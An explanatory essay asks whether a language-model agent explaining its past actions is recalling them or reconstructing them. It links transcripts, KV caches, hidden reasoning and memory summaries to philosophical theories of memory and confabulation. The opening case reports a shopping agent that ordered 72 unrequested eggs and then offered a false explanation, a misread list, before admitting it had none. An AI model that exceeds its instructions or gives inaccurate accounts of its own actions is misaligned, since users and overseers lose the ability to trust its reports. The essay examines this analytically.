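# Is a language model recalling or inferring when it explains its earlier actions?

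## The question, and how a model comes to describe its past

A large language model is a program that continues text. When developers connect one to tools, such as a web browser or a shopping cart, it becomes an agent that can act for a person over many steps. People later ask these agents what they did and why, and the agents answer in the first person. The model may have kept information from when it acted, or it may piece together an answer when asked. Deciding between these depends partly on how the software works and partly on what counts as remembering, which philosophers disagree about.

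*AI Agent Can’t Explain Why It Randomly Ordered its Human Meat Proxy* (Landymore, 2026) describes a small case from November 2026 that illustrates the question. Matt Smith, of the investment firm Rebellionaire, gave a shopping agent a photo of his grocery list, and 72 eggs arrived at his house. The agent wrote that it had put four cartons of 18 eggs in the cart that Smith checked out. When Smith asked why, it said it had no good answer and "can't find any note explaining why I chose 4". It then suggested that it had misread the line for eggs on the list. Smith pointed out that his list had no line for eggs, and the agent conceded that it had added them "without any reason".

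The agent was right that it had bought 72 eggs, since four cartons of 18 make 72, but it had trouble explaining why it bought them. Smith's correction rules out the agent's explanation as worded, but it doesn't show that the purchase had no explanation. The model may have mistaken another item on the list for eggs, and "without any reason" rules out that possibility along with every other. The receipt also can't show what state the model was in when it chose, such as whether it had represented anything on the list as eggs or how close it came to ordering one carton instead of four. An agent could report its purchase correctly from the receipt alone, and could even guess the right cause, without any access to its earlier state.

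### How a model writes, and what it leaves behind

A model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its weights are numbers, billions of them in a large model, that training adjusts and ordinary use does not change. Running the model on a text produces activations, which are temporary numbers at every token's position in every layer of the network. They depend on both the text and the weights. "The state the model was in" refers to these activations.

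The model uses the activations at the last position to compute a probability for each possible next token. The software then samples one token from that distribution, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Sampling discards information about the probabilities. If a model gives "4" a probability of 0.5 and "1" a probability of 0.4, and "4" is drawn, the text looks the same as if the model had been almost certain of "4". The probabilities are often less evenly split than this. *From Simulation to Enaction* (Asvin G. and Lindsey, 2026) found that the chat model Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct usually puts nearly all the probability on one token when it continues its own answers, and that it settles on a topic for an open-ended answer before writing the first word. In both cases, the activations can hold information that the text so far does not show.

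The transcript is the sequence of tokens the model receives as input, including its own earlier outputs and tool calls. A tool call is output that the surrounding software treats as a command, such as adding an item to a cart. The software carries out the command and appends the result to the transcript, and the model continues from there. *How Claude Code works*, Anthropic's documentation for a coding agent built on its Claude models, calls this software the harness. The harness also inserts other text. Anthropic warns that if the agent follows a rule the user never wrote, such as adding a co-author line to a code change, the rule may have come from a reminder the harness inserted. The reason for an action can therefore be in the transcript, where the model can read it, even though the user has never seen it.

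Hidden reasoning widens this gap. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer. The model samples this text one token at a time and builds on it, as it does with any other text, but users don't get to read it. According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, a developer receives either a summary of the reasoning or nothing. A different model writes the summary, and the model that did the reasoning never receives it. Instead, the developer sends back an encrypted copy of the full reasoning with the next message, and the server decrypts it and puts it back into the model's input. A user who compares an agent's later explanation with the summary is therefore checking it against a text that the model never received.

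A log is a record of an agent's actions that the software keeps, whether or not the model ever sees it. Claude Code writes every message, tool call and result to a file on the user's machine. There are now dedicated schemes for purchases. Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026) describes a payments protocol whose records can show, in a dispute, what information each participant had. Logs like these are good evidence of what happened, but they don't contain the model's activations.

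### What remains within a conversation, after a summary and in a new session

A session is one continuous conversation with its own transcript. When someone asks a model about an earlier action, how much information the model has depends heavily on whether the action happened in the same session and on what the software has done to the transcript since.

| | Same conversation | After a summary has replaced the older turns | New session |
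|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript of the act | Present, unless the software has cleared parts of it | A summary, sometimes with recent turns word for word | Absent, unless the software loads it |
| Hidden reasoning behind the act | Depends on the model and the service | Whatever the summary carries over | Absent |
| KV cache (stored vectors for each processed token) | Available, either kept or rebuilt | Usually gone for the replaced turns | Gone |
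| Memory file | Available if the software loads it | Available if the software loads it | Available if the software loads it |
| Log | Only if the software shows it to the model | Only if the software shows it to the model | Only if the software shows it to the model |

Even within one conversation, a model may or may not have access to its earlier hidden reasoning. OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, which covers GPT-5.5, illustrates a conversation that carries forward the input and output of each step but discards the reasoning. OpenAI's *Conversation state* describes a setting, for models that support it, that gives the model the available reasoning from all earlier turns. According to Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, each block of reasoning from recent Claude models is tied to everything before it in the conversation and to the models able to read it, and for some models also to the customer's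 account. If a developer switches a conversation from Claude Fable 5.1 to Claude Opus 5.5, the service drops the earlier reasoning. A user who then asks "why did you buy those?" is asking a model that did not make the purchase and cannot read the reasoning behind it, and the reply may not reveal this.

The software can also remove parts of the transcript. Anthropic's *Context editing* describes clearing old tool results, such as file contents, before the prompt reaches the model. An agent might then still have its own statement that it ordered four cartons, but not the store page it was looking at.

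Summaries are used because a model can take in only so much text at once. Anthropic's *Compaction overview* describes a summary, written by Claude, that replaces the older turns, and developers can choose to keep the latest turns word for word. In Claude Code, the summary keeps the user's requests and key pieces of code, but detailed early instructions may be lost. OpenAI instead passes on an encrypted item that is meant to carry forward "key prior state and reasoning" and is not intended to be readable by people. In a case like Smith's, a summary recording that the agent had bought groceries, including four cartons of eggs, would preserve the act but lose the photo, the only thing that could show whether a misreading was likely.

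When a system drops older tokens, it normally drops their cache entries too, but in at least one case some of their information survives. *Memento* (2026) trains models to summarize their own reasoning block by block and then drop the original blocks. The cached vectors for each summary retain information from the deleted block that the words of the summary do not convey. Removing this channel lowered accuracy on AIME24, a set of competition mathematics problems, by 15 percentage points. A system that passes on only the words of a summary, and computes new vectors from them, does not have this channel.

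A new session with the same model begins with the same weights and whatever text the software loads. Claude Code loads up to the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of a memory file, which Anthropic's *Explore the context window* describes as the model's notes to itself from previous sessions. Reopening a saved session, by contrast, restores the old conversation and adds to it. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) notes that developers usually build agents to reset after each task, but that a growing class keeps durable state such as lists of open commitments, permissions and audit records. One of its examples is a half-completed purchase. *Learning to Remember* (Han, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of memory designs, observes that external stores of text often last across sessions and stay open to inspection, whereas memory inside the model, from short-lived caches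 to edited weights, is the hardest kind to audit. This makes it harder to explain a past action, because the records that last longest are not the states that produced that action.

A model's answer may not reflect a text even when that text is in the transcript. In *My system denied having memories even though they were*, a forum user describes a persistent agent that stores every call to the model along with its full context. The agent denied having certain memories, but the user opened the stored call and found them in a block of "relevant memories" that included a sentence from six days earlier.

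### Three possible sources of an account

Suppose the agent is still in the original conversation when it writes that it misread the list. That statement could have come from three places.

A model's account of an earlier action could depend on states retained from that action. While the model was processing the photo, its activations may have represented some line as "eggs". The KV cache stores vectors computed from those activations, so that later tokens can attend to them. *Latent Introspection* (2026) includes a "pro-introspection document" with the architectural argument that the cache makes internal states from earlier positions available to later computation. The model may not use those states, however, and it also reads the plain words of the transcript through the same cache. An account counts as drawing on retained states when it depends on something in them beyond the text, such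 as an intention, and would have come out differently if that had been different.

The explanation could instead be a re-derivation, in which the model goes back to the list and the request, works out what it would do with them now, and presents the result as what it did. This may well give the right answer because the weights are the same, but it doesn't consult anything left over from the purchase. It can fail when the original choice was a fluke of sampling, because a fresh attempt will tend to produce the more likely choice and a tidy reason for it.

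The model could instead read the record as an outsider would. Agents that work from photos misread them fairly often, and a misreading can put an unexplained item in a cart. Any competent reader of the transcript, including a different model or Smith himself, could have offered that explanation. The remark about not finding a note sounds as if the model searched the record this way, but the wording of an answer is poor evidence of how the model produced it.

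*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) draws much the same distinctions in a narrower setting. In the experiment, someone else places a word in the model's turn as if the model had written it, which is called a prefill, and the model is then asked whether it meant to say that word. To answer, the model might "recompute what it would have said from raw inputs", or it might consult the intention it had computed earlier. Lindsey adds that there is a spectrum between the two, because a model can attend to representations at any stage between the raw input and the finished intention. Lindsey's definition of introspection excludes inference from the record. For example, a model might correctly infer from its odd replies earlier in a conversation that someone has talked it out of its usual rules. This would not count as introspection, because the model would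 be relying on its outputs.

A single answer can mix all of these. An agent might take the number of cartons from the transcript and re-derive a motive, while a retained state slightly influences its wording.

### Two things called recomputation

The word "recompute" is ambiguous here, because engineers also use it for rebuilding a cache. A cache takes up space on a server, so a service may discard it when a conversation is inactive. If Smith had waited until the next morning to ask about the eggs, the serving system might have had to run the model over the whole transcript again to restore the missing keys and values. The model would not make any of its earlier choices again during this process. The token "4" is already in the transcript, so the model processes it as given, and sampling starts only with the new answer. In principle, the same weights and tokens yield the same vectors, though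 in practice this does not always hold exactly.

Re-derivation, the sense Lindsey means, happens while the model is answering. The model reaches a conclusion about the past, for example that four cartons seemed right for a large household. That conclusion can be wrong even if every vector in the cache is unchanged since the purchase.

A server can rebuild a model's cache without the model re-deriving its reasons, and a model can re-derive its reasons without the cache being rebuilt. A model whose cache never left the server may use it only to look up the words of the list, and then work out a motive from scratch. Another may answer from a cache that the server rebuilt a second earlier, drawing on the restored states around the token "4" and re-deriving nothing. So the server's recomputing a model's past does not by itself show that the model cannot be recalling its reasons. Anyone who thinks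 it cannot would have to explain why restored states are not good enough, and that depends on what remembering requires.

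## Remembering as a causal link preserved by a trace

Suppose a woman visited the CN Tower in Toronto as a child, but knows this only because her parents later told her. She might say that she remembers going there. But she has kept a fact her parents told her, and she could have learned the same kind of fact about someone else's childhood. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Memory* (2017) uses a case like hers to distinguish semantic memory, which is memory for facts, from episodic memory, which is memory for events in one's own past.

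Facts can also be about one's own past, so subject matter does not separate the two. The psychologist Endel Tulving first described episodic memory as a store of information about what happened, where and when, but a person can learn all of that from a family story. Tulving later emphasized the experience of remembering, in particular the feeling of traveling back in time to relive an event. *Extended and Constructive Remembering* (Sutton and Windhorst, 2009) gives an example that lacks this feeling, in which someone knows that a bee stung them when they were 18 months old but cannot relive the sting.

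A person can also picture a past event accurately without remembering it. Langland-Hassan's *Propping up the Causal Theory* mentions a patient who can visualize their own heart surgery, but only from the surgeon's description. The patient was present and the picture is correct, yet the patient does not remember the operation. According to causal theories of memory, this is because the picture came from the surgeon's words and not from the patient's own experience.

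### Martin and Deutscher's conditions

The classic statement of this view is *Remembering*, a 1966 paper by the philosophers C. B. Martin and Max Deutscher. In *Remembering "remembering"* (1989), Deutscher recalls that they began with the intention to "define what it is to remember". Many philosophers then distrusted causal explanations of the mind, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy now describes the idea of a causal link as philosophical common sense. Martin and Deutscher started from three conditions, which Sutton and Windhorst quote:

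1. The person now represents the past thing, "within certain limits of accuracy".
2. The person observed that thing. If it was private, such as an itch, it was the person's own.
3. The past experience was "operative" in producing a state in the person, or a series of states, that was finally operative in producing the present representation.

A person can represent a past event without a mental image or a statement, for example by painting it. A swimmer's best way of remembering a particular swim might be to make the same movements again. Remembering an event also requires having observed it, which is why nobody alive remembers the Battle of Waterloo, however much they have read about it.

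The causal condition excludes accounts of the past that are accurate only by luck. In *Beyond the Causal Theory?* (2018), Michaelian and Robins imagine Roger, who attends a magic show and later loses all memory of his past in an accident. The accident also makes him prone to inventing stories about himself, and one of them happens to match the show in every detail. Roger was there and his story is accurate, but he isn't remembering, because his experience of the show played no part in producing the story.

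Martin and Deutscher use "operative" to mean a cause that may be necessary or sufficient for its effect but doesn't have to be either. Someone can therefore remember a dinner even if a friend was about to describe it and would have prompted the same account anyway. The experience must still help produce the account, so a person who can report the dinner only because the friend has just described it doesn't remember it.

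### Kent, Gray and the wrong kind of cause

Remembering requires more than a causal link to the experience. In Martin and Deutscher's best-known example, Kent is in an accident and describes it to his friend Gray. A second accident erases Kent's memory of the first. Gray then repeats the description to Kent, who can again describe the first accident accurately. Kent may even forget that Gray told him about it, and sincerely believe that he remembers it.

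Kent's experience is one cause of his new account. If he had not been in the accident, he would have had nothing to tell Gray, and Gray would have had nothing to tell him. But Kent has relearned what happened, and is now in much the same position as anyone else who has heard Gray's story. Philosophers call this a deviant causal chain because the experience causes the account, but not in the way that remembering requires.

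Martin and Deutscher exclude Kent's case by also requiring the experience to have produced the state that is active in the person when something prompts the account. Kent's second accident destroyed any such state, and the one now active comes from Gray's story. Langland-Hassan points out that the states in a series must also be of the same kind. Otherwise the series could run from Kent's brain to Gray's and back through conversation.

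Martin and Deutscher, as Sutton and Windhorst explain, rejected the rule that the causal chain must stay inside the person's body, because it would include some cases that aren't remembering and exclude some that are. In one example, a student who can't remember some chemical formulas inscribes them on his palm with a hot needle and reads them by touch in the exam. The chain never leaves his body, but he remembers only what he inscribed, not what he read in the book. In another example, creatures receive a metal box at birth and can remember nothing without it. When connected to the box, they remember as people do, without consulting it first. Martin and Deutscher count this as remembering, even though the chain leaves the body. They care about how a stored state contributes to the account, wherever that state is located.

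People often need reminders, so a theory that excludes Kent must still allow for prompting. Martin and Deutscher set no limit on how long or detailed a reminder can be, as long as a state left by the original experience is also active when the person remembers. Deutscher later discussed a variant in which Kent does remember. The accident starts to come back to him while he relates what Gray has told him, and he is on the verge of recalling much more than Gray supplied.

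Sutton and Windhorst add a real example of an older couple trying to name the shows they had seen on their honeymoon about 50 years earlier. One of them recalled that John Hanson had been in a show, and the other then remembered the title, *Desert Song*. The performer's name didn't contain the title, so remembering it must have depended on both the prompt and something the second person had retained.

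Correct details that go beyond the prompt are therefore good but not conclusive evidence of a surviving trace. Sutton and Windhorst point out that once Kent believes he was in an accident, he may fill in plausible details from general knowledge, and some of these may be right.

### Why the trace must resemble the experience

Another deviant chain led Martin and Deutscher to specify what the trace must be like. Suppose an event leaves a man so suggestible that he believes whatever anyone tells him about his past, and someone later describes that event to him. The event produced his suggestible state, which lasted until the conversation and helped produce his account, so he meets all the conditions given so far. But the details of his account came entirely from the speaker, and he would have believed a false story just as readily.

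Martin and Deutscher respond that the state must be a "structural analogue" of the thing remembered, to the extent that the person can represent that thing accurately. The groove in a gramophone record is a rough example, because its shape varies with the music. If a witness can recall a red car and a wet road, something in the trace must correspond to the car's color and something else to the road's wetness. The suggestible state has no features that correspond to the details of the event.

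The philosopher Sven Bernecker has objected that this requirement assumes that the mind and the world share a single natural structure. Sutton and Windhorst reply that Martin and Deutscher require only that the trace have at least as many features as there are details the person can relate. Martin and Deutscher also doubted that it makes sense to speak of all the features of anything, so they did not expect a trace to mirror an event completely.

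Most causal theorists have nevertheless dropped the requirement, because they think scientists should find out how brains encode the past. They say only that the linking state must be a memory trace, so they need another way to exclude the suggestible man. Michaelian and Robins interpret the causal theory as requiring the trace to represent the event and supply the content of what the person recalls. This would exclude the suggestible man without saying how the brain stores that content.

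### Remembering without realizing it

None of these conditions requires people to know they are remembering. Martin and Deutscher describe a painter who agrees to paint an imaginary scene and paints a detailed farmyard, with a house and several people in particular clothes. His parents recognize it as a real farm that he saw just once, as a child. He believes he made the scene up, but Martin and Deutscher conclude that he is remembering, because they can see no other explanation for the likeness.

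If they are right, a person's conviction cannot settle whether that person is remembering. Kent wrongly believes he remembers the accident, while the painter is remembering a farm he believes he invented.

The philosopher Dorothea Debus disputes this verdict on the painter. She argues that a genuine memory must be something the person is disposed to take into account when judging what happened, and the painter ignores the farmyard when he thinks about his past. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests, as a compromise, that the painter remembers, but not episodically, because he has no sense of reliving the visit.

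Hoerl (2014), in *Remembering Events*, instead describes the painter as consciously using knowledge he has kept of what certain things look like, without remembering the visit to the farm. On Hoerl's view, remembering an event is an activity, and people engaged in it know that they are remembering. If event memories could also be unconscious, people would need some feature of experience to recognize when they were consciously remembering. Hume proposed vividness and Russell proposed familiarity, but Hoerl thinks such attempts have largely failed.

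On Hoerl's alternative, the childhood visit still helps explain the picture. The disagreement is about whether a surviving effect of the visit is enough to make the painting a case of remembering that visit. If Hoerl or Debus is right, a causal link through a trace could be necessary for remembering an event but not sufficient.

### Traces that many events share

The more serious objection is to the theory's account of traces. Michaelian and Robins explain that Martin and Deutscher's theory depends on each trace being a distinct state with distinct content. Otherwise, nobody could say which past event a recollection came from. Research on memory has cast doubt on both assumptions.

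The brain may not store experiences separately. On the distributed view, which John Sutton developed in detail, each experience changes the strength of many connections in a network, and other experiences change the same connections. Sutton describes memories as "blended, not laid down independently once and for all". Sarah Robins argues that, if so, a trace has no distinguishable causal history, and the causal theory can no longer separate remembering from relearning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes a possible reply, which is that a network can produce a distinct pattern of activity at retrieval even if it stores everything together. This explains how someone can recall one event clearly, but not what makes it a recollection of that event instead of a similar one.

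Retrieval can also alter what the brain has stored. *The computational nature of memory modification* presents a theory in which the brain modifies an old memory when new observations seem to have the same underlying cause as old ones, and forms a new memory when they seem to have a new cause. Such changes are not always a problem for the causal theory, because a trace could change many times and still lead back to one event. Rugg and Renoult (2025), who hold that a memory must have a causal connection to a past event, suggest that re-encoding probably extends the chain from the original experience to the trace a person can use today. Changes become a problem for the theory when they mix in material from other events.

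Recollections also contain material that was not in the experience. People often remember parts of a scene that were outside their field of view. Sutton and Windhorst imagine a witness who sees a car crash in poor light and remembers a green car as blue. Someone then tells the witness that the car was green, and the witness comes to remember it as green. The new recollection is more accurate, but the color in it does not come from the crash. Sutton and Windhorst conclude that Martin and Deutscher might have to give up either the requirement of accuracy or the requirement of a continuous causal chain.

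A causal theorist could reply that the witness remembers the crash and has relearned the color. This seems reasonable for a single detail, but it leaves open how much of a recollection has to come from the event. Michaelian and Robins observe that many experiences can contribute to one trace, and many traces to one recollection. A recollection may then have suitable causal links to several events, although the person is remembering only one. The remembered event sometimes supplies most of the content, sometimes very little, and sometimes none. If the same mental process produces all of these recollections, it is hard to see why a small amount of content from the event should decide which are memories.

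Langland-Hassan notes that some researchers still defend traces that each belong to a single event, and have found some empirical support for them. The objection is therefore strongest against a theory that requires every trace to belong to one event.

### Repairs to the theory

Bernecker keeps most of the original theory. He requires an uninterrupted chain of traces between the experience and the recollection, but doesn't require the content to stay the same. Someone who received a bicycle and later recalls only receiving a gift still remembers, because the recollection loses detail without adding any. He accepts that the brain may spread a trace over many connections, but holds that at the psychological level the trace still passes on content from the experience.

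Robins (2016), in *Contiguity and the causal theory of memory*, argues that requiring an uninterrupted chain is too weak to exclude relearning and too strong to allow prompting. Relearning and prompting are both ordinary causal relations. They seem wayward only because of what we want to count as remembering, so we can't decide which to accept by giving a more detailed account of causation. On Robins's own account, remembering requires both an accurate representation of the event and information retained from experiencing it. Someone who retains information but represents the event inaccurately is misremembering, and someone who gives an inaccurate account without any retained information is confabulating. This allows for some reconstruction, but information from the particular event must survive. Robins has also argued that traces of single events are consistent with the changes that neuroscientists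 observe in stored memories.

Markus Werning proposes that a "minimal trace" causally links a recollection to an earlier experience without representing it, and that the person reconstructs the scene by combining the trace with general knowledge. *Project P6* of FOR 2812, a research group on memory at Bochum, opposes both the idea that traces preserve content and the idea that remembering needs no trace. *From Minimal Traces to Scenarios of the Past*, by Righetti, Fayyaz and colleagues, offers a computer model as a proof of principle. Such a model can show that this reconstruction is possible, but not that people remember this way. Minimal traces make it easy to understand why recollections contain so much added material. However, Martin and Deutscher excluded the suggestible man by appealing to the structure of the trace, and a theory that gives the trace no content needs a different reason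 to exclude him.

Denis Perrin locates the causal link in mental processes. Perceiving a scene is a constructive process, and constructing a scene once makes it easier to construct again. An experience can therefore help to produce a later recollection without passing any content to it. Perrin's theory still requires the earlier process to affect the later one, but Michaelian and Robins object that it doesn't yet say which effects of this kind are appropriate for remembering. For example, someone may find it easy to picture tying their shoes because they have done it hundreds of times, but that ease doesn't connect what they picture to any particular morning.

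Langland-Hassan builds a theory around this problem. He remembers well the one time he made saag paneer, six months ago. He has made oatmeal about once a week for three months and can no longer remember the first time, even though he can picture it just as accurately. If each breakfast had left its own trace, the later ones should not have erased the first. Perhaps all the traces survive and he can't tell them apart, but then storing new traces would leave him able to remember fewer events.

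He suggests that repetition removes a belief rather than a trace. Making saag paneer caused him to believe that he had made it only once. He has kept that belief, along with stored material about his kitchen and the ingredients, much of which may come from other occasions. When he remembers making the dish, he uses that material to build the scene, and the belief connects the scene to one particular evening. Kent does not meet the condition of having retained such a belief, because after his second accident he gets his belief about the first one from Gray.

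This can't explain how people remember events they know have happened many times. For these, Langland-Hassan relies on recent perception. In his example, Jonah locks his apartment door, walks down the hallway and becomes unsure whether he locked it. Having just seen himself do it makes the scene temporarily easier to picture. He has a sense of familiarity, unconsciously attributes it to a recent experience, and remembers locking the door.

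Experiments by the psychologist Whittlesea support part of this explanation. Participants briefly saw a list of words, followed by a target word behind varying amounts of visual noise. They read the target aloud and indicated whether it had been on the list. When there was less noise, they read the word faster and were more likely to say wrongly that it had been on the list. Participants who knew that the noise varied were no longer likely to make this mistake. People seem to treat ease of processing as a sign of recent experience unless they have another explanation for it. The results do not show whether Jonah remembers locking the door or correctly infers that he did.

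The same question arises about the saag paneer, because the belief connecting the recollection to the event is itself a memory of a fact. Langland-Hassan accepts that remembering is partly like inference, and says the final verdict depends on whether people often use such beliefs in uncontroversial cases of remembering. If he is right, someone who inferred part of an account may still have remembered the event. He still requires the experience to help cause the recollection, a requirement that simulation theorists reject.

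## Remembering as reliable reconstruction

People can picture next week's dinner in some detail, although no memory trace of it exists yet. The philosopher Kourken Michaelian thinks people can remember last week's dinner in much the same way. According to the simulation theory of memory, which Michaelian set out in the 2016 book *Mental Time Travel*, to remember is to imagine the past reliably. De Brigard (2025), in *Simulationism and Memory Traces*, states the theory as two conditions. A person remembers a past event if and only if:

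1. The person now represents the event.
2. A properly functioning, and hence reliable, episodic construction system produces this representation, while aiming to represent an event from the person's own past.

The episodic construction system is whatever people use to picture particular events, including future events and events that could have happened but didn't. It is reliable if it tends to produce mostly accurate representations under normal conditions, though even a reliable system can make several errors in a row by chance. The aim matters because the same system pictures both last week's dinner and next week's. Michaelian counts every event a person was involved in as part of that person's own past, whether or not they experienced it.

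Unlike Martin and Deutscher's conditions, these don't require that the person observed the event or that their experience of it helped produce the memory. Michaelian accepts that people often use information they stored at the time, but claims that remembering doesn't require it.

### Evidence from errors and amnesia

Some of the evidence comes from mistakes that healthy people make. De Brigard describes a 1981 experiment in which Brewer and Treyens asked participants to wait in an office, then gave them a surprise test on what was in it. The office contained typical objects, such as a telephone, and odd ones, such as a cowboy hat. Participants were more likely to report an object that wasn't there if offices usually contain it. In another procedure, people study a list of related words, such as "bed", "tired" and "dream", and later often remember seeing "sleep", which was not on the list.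 In "lost in the mall" studies, experimenters led some participants to remember getting lost in a shopping mall as children, although this had never happened. These errors are all plausible, which suggests that people build memories partly from general knowledge.

Amnesia provides another kind of evidence. In 1985, Tulving reported the case of K.C., who after a head injury could neither recollect any event from his life nor imagine events in his future. Andonovski, Sutton and McCarroll (2024) note in *Eliminating episodic memory?* that later studies found similar problems in other people with damage to the hippocampus, a part of the brain important for memory. Brain scans also show that the default mode network, a set of brain regions, is active both when people remember and when they imagine.

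In *Remembering and relearning*, Álvarez explains how simulation theorists get from these findings to their theory. If one system produces both memories and thoughts about the future, and it can picture the future without a memory trace, it should be able to picture the past without one. And if some of the information in a memory can come from outside the experience, it seems arbitrary to deny that all of it could.

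Neither step is compelling. The system might need a trace to represent the past even though it has to represent the future without one. Someone can also accept that a memory contains outside information while requiring that some of its content come from the event. McCarroll (2020) takes this position in *Remembering the Personal Past*, accepting that people construct their memories but insisting on a trace.

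De Brigard used to identify the construction system with the default mode network, but now thinks this was a mistake. The network is also active in addiction and when people process the meanings of words, and mice and rats have one too. K.C. could discuss time travel and explain why the future doesn't affect the past. De Brigard now claims only that people need a healthy hippocampus to picture episodes that unfold over time. That claim still connects remembering with imagining, but it doesn't support the existence of a single system whose function is to simulate events.

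### Why reliability might replace the trace

In *Confabulating, Misremembering, Relearning*, Michaelian (2016) also argues that a causal theory that allows for construction must require a reliable process as well as a memory trace. In one example, a man with a malfunctioning memory makes up an account of what he did yesterday. A trace of a real conversation with his wife leads him to mention a conversation with her, but he invents the topic and the place. He is confabulating, even though a trace has influenced his account. Michaelian thinks the man still wouldn't be remembering if the invented details happened to be right.

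Michaelian then argues that once the theory requires reliability, it no longer needs the trace. Philosophers of perception discuss a similar case, in which someone facing a thick wall has experiences that reliably match what is happening behind it, although nothing behind the wall causes them. Some think this person sees through the wall, but nobody knows of a mechanism that would make this possible. Michaelian thinks memory without causation is much less mysterious, because a mechanism that lets people imagine the future reliably might also let them imagine the past reliably.

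The example of the confabulating man shows at most that a trace isn't enough for remembering. The two sides disagree about whether reliable reconstruction without a trace counts as remembering, and the answer determines whether a trace is necessary. Such reconstruction can also be only so reliable. General knowledge may be enough to picture an ordinary family dinner, but not the one at which somebody dropped the serving dish. To get that right, a person needs either something retained from the evening or information from someone else who was there.

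Michaelian accepts that information from other people can be enough for someone to remember an event. Suppose researchers try to implant a false memory of getting lost in a mall, not knowing that the participant really did get lost in one when he was too young to count as experiencing it. If he pictures the event accurately, on Michaelian's view "he simply remembers the episode". Aranyosi (2020), in *Mental time travel and disjunctivism*, points out that although Michaelian writes of "re-experiencing" past episodes, his theory doesn't require the person to have experienced them before.

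### A classification of memory errors

The causal and simulation theories also classify mistakes differently. Robins classifies them by accuracy and retained information, and uses the word lists as the main example of misremembering. People wrongly remember "sleep" because they retained the theme of the list, so the error depends partly on successful memory.

Michaelian objects that these two conditions aren't enough. They don't distinguish Kent from Roger, since both give accurate accounts without retained information, even though Kent was told what happened and Roger made up a story that matched the magic show by chance. They also don't distinguish an inaccurate account that a person invented from one based on false information in a diary.

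Michaelian therefore replaces retention with two other conditions, reliability and internality. An account meets the internality condition if the person contributes some of its content. In the table, "veridical" means accurate and "falsidical" means inaccurate. In every case, the person believes they are remembering.

| | Internal | Reliable | Accurate | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remembering | Yes | Yes | Yes | Someone recalls "bed", which was on the list |
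| Misremembering | Yes | Yes | No | Someone recalls "sleep", which wasn't |
| Veridical confabulation | Yes | No | Yes | A patient invents a talk with his wife yesterday, and happens to be right |
| Falsidical confabulation | Yes | No | No | A patient known as SD reports winning a race the day before and getting a piece of meat as the prize |
| Veridical relearning | No | Yes | Yes | Someone gets a forgotten trip entirely from a careful diary |
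| Falsidical relearning | No | Yes | No | The careful diary has the wrong town, and the reader repeats it |
| Veridical relearning | No | No | Yes | A careless diary happens to be right about the trip |
| Falsidical relearning | No | No | No | A careless diary is wrong about the trip |

Relearning appears four times because its reliability depends on the diary and on how carefully the person uses it. A confabulation can occasionally be true, even though the process that produces it is faulty. SD's story combined real elements from different events. He had been a runner and had once injured his knee in a race.

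Robins objects that the use of reliability here predicts more frequent memory errors in patients than in healthy people, which is hard to check outside the laboratory. Michaelian replies that reliability is a property of a process, not of a person. A patient who used a faulty process only occasionally might make few errors overall, but would still be confabulating whenever they used it. Michaelian also accepts Robins's explanation of the word lists. A simulation theorist can agree that people recall "sleep" because they retained the theme, as long as retention isn't part of the definition of misremembering.

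Ordinary "lost in the mall" cases don't fit neatly into the table. The participant imagines an event at the experimenter's request and later mistakes it for a memory. The imagining works properly, but the participant fails to keep track of where the image came from. Michaelian suggests that successful remembering may also require adequate monitoring of such sources.

Bernecker has objected that people can have memories they aren't justified in believing, and can be justified in believing what they confabulate. In *Confabulating as Unreliable Imagining*, Michaelian (2018) replies that the simulation theory allows for unjustified memories and that justified confabulation isn't possible.

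### Keeping relearning out

Without a causal condition, the simulation theory needs some other way to exclude Kent. Gray is an honest friend with an accurate story, so Kent's account could easily be reliable and accurate. Only the internality condition could then exclude him.

A causal theorist would say that the content a person contributes has to be information retained from the event. Michaelian also counts content that the person generates while reconstructing the event, since otherwise the internality condition would again require a memory trace. This makes the condition easy to satisfy, because Kent contributes something if he adds a wet road to Gray's story.

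Michaelian applies the internality condition to the moment of relearning, and allows that the person may remember the event afterwards. McCarroll objects that relearned information can become internal in this way, and the theory then counts the person as remembering. The condition could exclude Kent while he is repeating what Gray has just said, but not later, when he has forgotten the conversation and is most likely to be mistaken for someone who remembers.

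According to Álvarez, Michaelian has since abandoned internality for a more general reason. Simulation theorists want to base their theory on the science of memory, but the only reason for the internality condition was the intuition that relearning isn't remembering. Álvarez concludes that they should accept some relearning as remembering. Suppose the woman who visited the CN Tower as a child forgot the visit, as small children do, heard about it from her parents and then forgot those conversations. On this view, if she now pictures the visit accurately and her memory is working normally, she remembers it. Álvarez leaves Kent's case open, because Kent's injury may have damaged his construction system.

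Some causal theories have similar trouble excluding relearning. On the distributed view, many experiences shape each trace, and hearing Gray's story could be one of them. Under Werning's theory of minimal traces, people can experience an event indirectly through a vivid description, and Álvarez argues that Kent could acquire a new trace of the accident this way. A causal theorist could require the trace to come from the person's own experience of the event, but Álvarez thinks only intuition supports this requirement.

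The difference between remembering and relearning also matters in practice. Robins compares it to the difference between eyewitness testimony and hearsay. Since Gray's story originally came from Kent, an investigator who treated their matching accounts as independent would count one report twice. If Gray had changed the color of the car, Kent would now give the wrong color just as sincerely. Even if a simulation theorist calls both men's accounts reliable, the investigator still needs to know where Kent's came from.

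### Accuracy by luck

Reliability is meant to exclude people who are right by luck, and it excludes Roger because the process that produced his story usually produces false ones. But a reliable process can also produce a true answer by luck. Suppose "sleep" was on the list, but one participant missed it because she was coughing. She later recalls it only because it fits the theme, so she would have given the same answer if it had not been on the list. She still satisfies all three of Michaelian's conditions, because her memory is working normally, she supplies the word herself and she is right.

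A similar problem arises in Gettier cases, where someone has a justified belief that is true only by luck, as when they read the correct time from a stopped clock. In *A virtue theory of memory error* (2021), Michaelian calls the equivalent in memory "mnemic luck" and concedes that existing simulation theories don't deal with it adequately. The proposed remedy borrows from virtue theories of knowledge, which generally require a belief to be true because of the believer's competence. For memory, this would require an account to be accurate because the process behind it is reliable.

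The implication for the participant who coughed is unclear. She is right partly because her memory is good at picking up themes, but that competence has little to do with whether "sleep" appeared. A causal theorist can say more simply that she doesn't remember seeing the word because she never saw it.

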